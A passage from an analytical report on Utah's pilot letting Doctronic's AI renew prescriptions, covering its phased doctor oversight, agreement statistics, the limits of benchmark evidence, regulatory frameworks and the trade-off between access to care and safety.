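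Utah's AI prescription renewals exclude controlled substances and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list of eligible drugs, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. According to the same memo, thyroid tests, and kidney tests for patients on metformin, are among the results that could help a clinician decide on a renewal.

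A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

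The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. But Medical Economics (2026) describes the first phase as 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so this could mean 2,250 advance reviews. The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the difference.

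The state also agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against Doctronic for these renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement. The same protection covers a doctor whose name appears on a renewal but who never dealt with the patient, though patients keep the right to sue.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200 for almost everyone. In its May memo, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Medical Economics reports that the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Michelle Mello of Stanford still finds the contract unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians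 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### The first nine months

The state's medical licensing board learned of the program only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

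The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. They also said they could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

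The May memo did accept some of the doctors' concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

Results from the first five months look good at first sight. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the remaining 9%. They agreed with 69% of the decisions to involve a doctor and thought the other 31% were too cautious. Overall, doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases, and in more than half of the disagreements they thought it was too cautious.

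Doctronic cites a higher figure, 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, this is the share of renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate, after a second doctor reviewed those the first hadn't approved. The 91% figure is fairer because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it.

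Even the 91% figure has weaknesses, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. They couldn't notice a symptom that nobody had asked about, a limitation they shared with the reviewers of written records in Nigeria. Utah has begun an independent review.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. A clinician had to authorise every renewal, so this is reassuring about the AI and clinicians together but is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

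The system has also completed far fewer renewals than one would expect from the 72% figure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites a report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The two figures may count different things, because someone who fails the identity check or asks for an unlisted drug makes a request but may never reach the point where the AI recommends anything.

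Phase one was still under way in August. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has also approved healthcare AI pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

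### What 99.2% agreement can establish

The 99.2% comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study whose authors include Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. It compared the AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. In its proposal to the state, the company summarised the results as 81% agreement on the most likely diagnosis, 99.2% agreement on treatment, and no clinical hallucinations.

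An agreement rate of 99.2% means four disagreements in 500 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate is about 0.2% to 2%, or 2,000 to 20,000 disagreements per million decisions. Many would be harmless, since two doctors can reasonably choose different treatments, but the study is too small to show how many would be harmful.

Agreement with clinicians is also weak evidence of correctness unless the clinicians are nearly always right. Suppose every plan is either right or wrong, and the clinicians' plans are wrong in 5% of cases. An AI that agrees with them 99.2% of the time could be wrong in as few as 4.2% of cases, if the clinicians were wrong in every disagreement, or as many as 5.8%, if the AI was.

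The study's results suggest that the clinicians' decisions were an imperfect standard for judging the AI. When the AI's diagnosis differed from the clinician's, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. The standard for counting treatment plans as aligned also seems to have been loose. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases, but the treatment plans differed in only four, so at least 90 patients had two different diagnoses with treatment plans that counted as aligned. That may be sensible for urgent care, where a doctor might recommend rest and fluids for any of several infections.

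A high rate of agreement with doctors can also be misleading for renewals, because doctors would probably approve most requests. If doctors would approve 97 of every 100, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss all three patients who needed a different decision. Doctronic's system doesn't approve everything, since it passed more than a quarter of cases to a doctor. A better measure of safety would be how many of the patients who need a different decision the system identifies.

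Even a much larger study of urgent care would leave a gap in the evidence for renewals, because a renewal depends on different information. An urgent-care patient can describe a complaint, but a patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel fine while her kidneys are getting worse, which only a blood test would show. According to the state's own memo, long-term records are most informative in managing chronic disease, and neither a record of filled prescriptions nor a single AI conversation reliably captures what has changed.

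The memo nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or book a free video visit, but require neither. It argued that the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, but the inclusion of metformin and levothyroxine weakens that argument.

Utah's decision provides some direct evidence that test results persuade officials to allow an AI product, which earlier sections found little of. Medical Economics reports that officials said the 500-case analysis informed their decision, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) says the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The department also had doctors and pharmacists review the drug list and required the phased reviews. But the study tested a task other than renewals, and the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to repeat it on renewals before launch.

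### What other rules demand

Utah can waive only its own laws. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The FDA can regulate medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not analyse medical images, and let the professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA doesn't review the accuracy of exempt software before sale, so the developer needs no benchmark score. The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can check the advice will do so effectively, but the physicians in the dermatology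 experiment often failed to.

This exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Whether such software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, so a chatbot that offers general health information may avoid FDA review even if people use it to decide whether to go to hospital. If the software needs FDA permission, the developer must show that it is safe and effective for its stated purpose, or equivalent to a product already on the market. Accuracy on stored cases can help show this. A score on a general medical exam would not be enough, because it doesn't test the stated purpose.

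The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, or if it triages emergency patients. Developers of high-risk AI must manage risks, document and log how the system works, allow for human oversight, and monitor it after sale. They must also declare its accuracy, which is the only one of these duties that a benchmark score could help them meet. The duties were originally to apply to emergency triage from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for triage and August 2028 for devices.

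The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill sets no test, so the state and the FDA would decide whether a benchmark score was enough. It would still require more than Utah's pilot does, because Doctronic started with only the state's permission.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for AI with common standards, similar to the one for doctors. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes him as saying that Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Medical boards require doctors to complete supervised training as well as pass exams, so an AI licence would also need some equivalent of that training. Utah's first phase is arguably an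 attempt at one.

### Better evidence and what it would cost

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper at the leading machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that benchmark scores should never be used to justify deployment. It argues that developers should use benchmarks only to find promising models, then test those models in prospective studies, which follow new patients from the start. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest scores helped patients.

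Prospective studies are expensive and slow. The Kenyan trial followed nearly 10,000 patients and still couldn't establish whether AI advice reduced treatment failures. By the time a larger trial finished, the developer might have replaced the model. A strict ban on relying on benchmarks would also be excessive for some low-risk uses, such as drafting an appointment reminder that a receptionist reads before sending, though the case for a ban is much stronger for unsupervised prescribing.

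A cheaper proposal comes from Raman and colleagues, whose breakdown of the Oxford results separated what a better benchmark could fix from what it couldn't. They propose BenchmarkCards, short forms on which a benchmark's designers record who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the relevant facts, whether the model makes the final decision, and what outcome counts. A hospital or regulator then notes whether each answer also holds where it plans to use the model. For Doctronic's 500 cases, a simplified card might look like this:

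| Question | The 500-case study | Unsupervised renewals in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Diagnose and treat an urgent complaint | Decide whether a long-term drug is still suitable |
| What information matters most? | The patient's current symptoms | Changes since the last prescription, including lab results |
| Who makes the final decision? | A clinician treated the patient | The AI, unless it passes the case on |
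| What outcome counts? | Agreement with the clinician | The patient's health over months |

None of the four answers in the middle column is true of the renewals. Filling in the card takes perhaps an hour, and an official who read it would immediately see which evidence was missing. But the card only documents what is missing, and although Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences require the cards with new benchmarks, that wouldn't oblige a company or a state to act on them.

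In staged evaluation, their second proposal, researchers start from a benchmark, test these assumptions one at a time and measure performance again before deployment. Checking an assumption can take much less data than a full benchmark. To learn whether patients leave out important facts, for example, researchers could compare some patients' answers with their medical records.

Across Utah's three phases, supervision decreases but the main measures stay the same. The agreement lists the AI's approval rate, how often it agrees with doctors, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, customer satisfaction and speed. None of these is a health outcome, and the agreement sets no pass mark for any of them. The state says it will also track safety and whether patients keep taking their medicines, but it has left most measures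 of benefit for later phases.

Testing before launch could have filled much of the gap with a modest amount of work. Independent doctors could write 300 renewal requests that look routine but are dangerous, such as one from a patient who has just started an interacting drug. If the AI caught all 300, its true miss rate on similar cases would probably be below 1%. Five hundred ordinary visits can't establish this because they may include only a few dangerous cases. If three doctors each spent ten minutes on every request, the work would take 150 hours in total. The result would still depend on whether the doctors had anticipated the dangers that occur with real patients.

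No test before launch can cover later changes to the system. Mello warns that once an institution has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because the company's doctors found many of the system's decisions too cautious. That may well help patients, but the 91% agreement would then be a result that was measured on an earlier version.

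Phase three's random checks would be slow to detect a rare problem. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the system issues 1,000 a month, doctors who check 5% to 10% of renewals would take 10 to 20 months, on average, to find the first dangerous one. They could find it sooner by checking more renewals of riskier drugs.

Hospitals can also learn from users' feedback. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system built into the patient records software of an academic medical centre, where staff could give each answer a thumbs up or down. They trained a simple program to predict, before the AI replied, whether the user would reject the answer. Given one rejected and one accepted answer, the program assigned the rejected one a higher risk of rejection about 72% of the time. Including the user's profession and department improved the predictions,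 because different staff reject answers for different reasons.

This kind of monitoring is cheap, but staff rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%), and nurses gave feedback far more readily than junior doctors. Ratings also don't reliably identify errors, because users may reject a correct answer or approve one that leaves out something vital. Patients who get the refill they asked for have even less reason to complain, so a service like Doctronic's would need to track their health as well as their ratings.

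### The cost of waiting

Meeting all of these demands takes time, and patients without access to a doctor may suffer in the meantime. For example, a person whose blood pressure prescription runs out may stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. According to Doctronic's proposal, new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

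Not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including their cost. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so roughly 375 of those deaths a year would be linked to that difficulty in Utah. This estimate is very rough, because people who skip their medicines differ from others in many ways, and an online refill doesn't make a drug affordable. But if the service prevented even a tenth of those 375 deaths, the benefit could outweigh many errors.

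Supporters can also object that critics compare the AI with an ideal doctor. According to the memo, clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little review, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. In an emergency, a Utah pharmacist may already supply up to 30 days of a non-controlled drug, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. In Wu and colleagues' test on real consultations, doing nothing led to potentially severe errors more often than following any of the models.

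These are good reasons to offer renewals online but weaker reasons to remove the doctor. In phase one, a patient in a remote county can already request a refill from home at night for $4, and a doctor reviews it before it goes to the pharmacy. Phase three would save that doctor's time and perhaps some hours of waiting. Because doctors are scarce, the saving could matter a great deal if millions of people used the service. It matters very little so far, with fewer than 600 renewals completed in nine months. Utah can therefore collect better evidence for now without closing the service to anyone.

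People without a regular doctor are also most at risk from a wrong renewal, because nobody else is likely to notice it. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which reduces this risk but requires an appointment that some of them couldn't get.

The state acknowledges that it doesn't know what kind of patient chooses the service. Doctronic could ask users what they would have done without it, and pharmacy records could show whether they go without their medicines less often than before. If most users would otherwise have called their doctor's office, the argument that patients need the service because they lack access to care would be much weaker.
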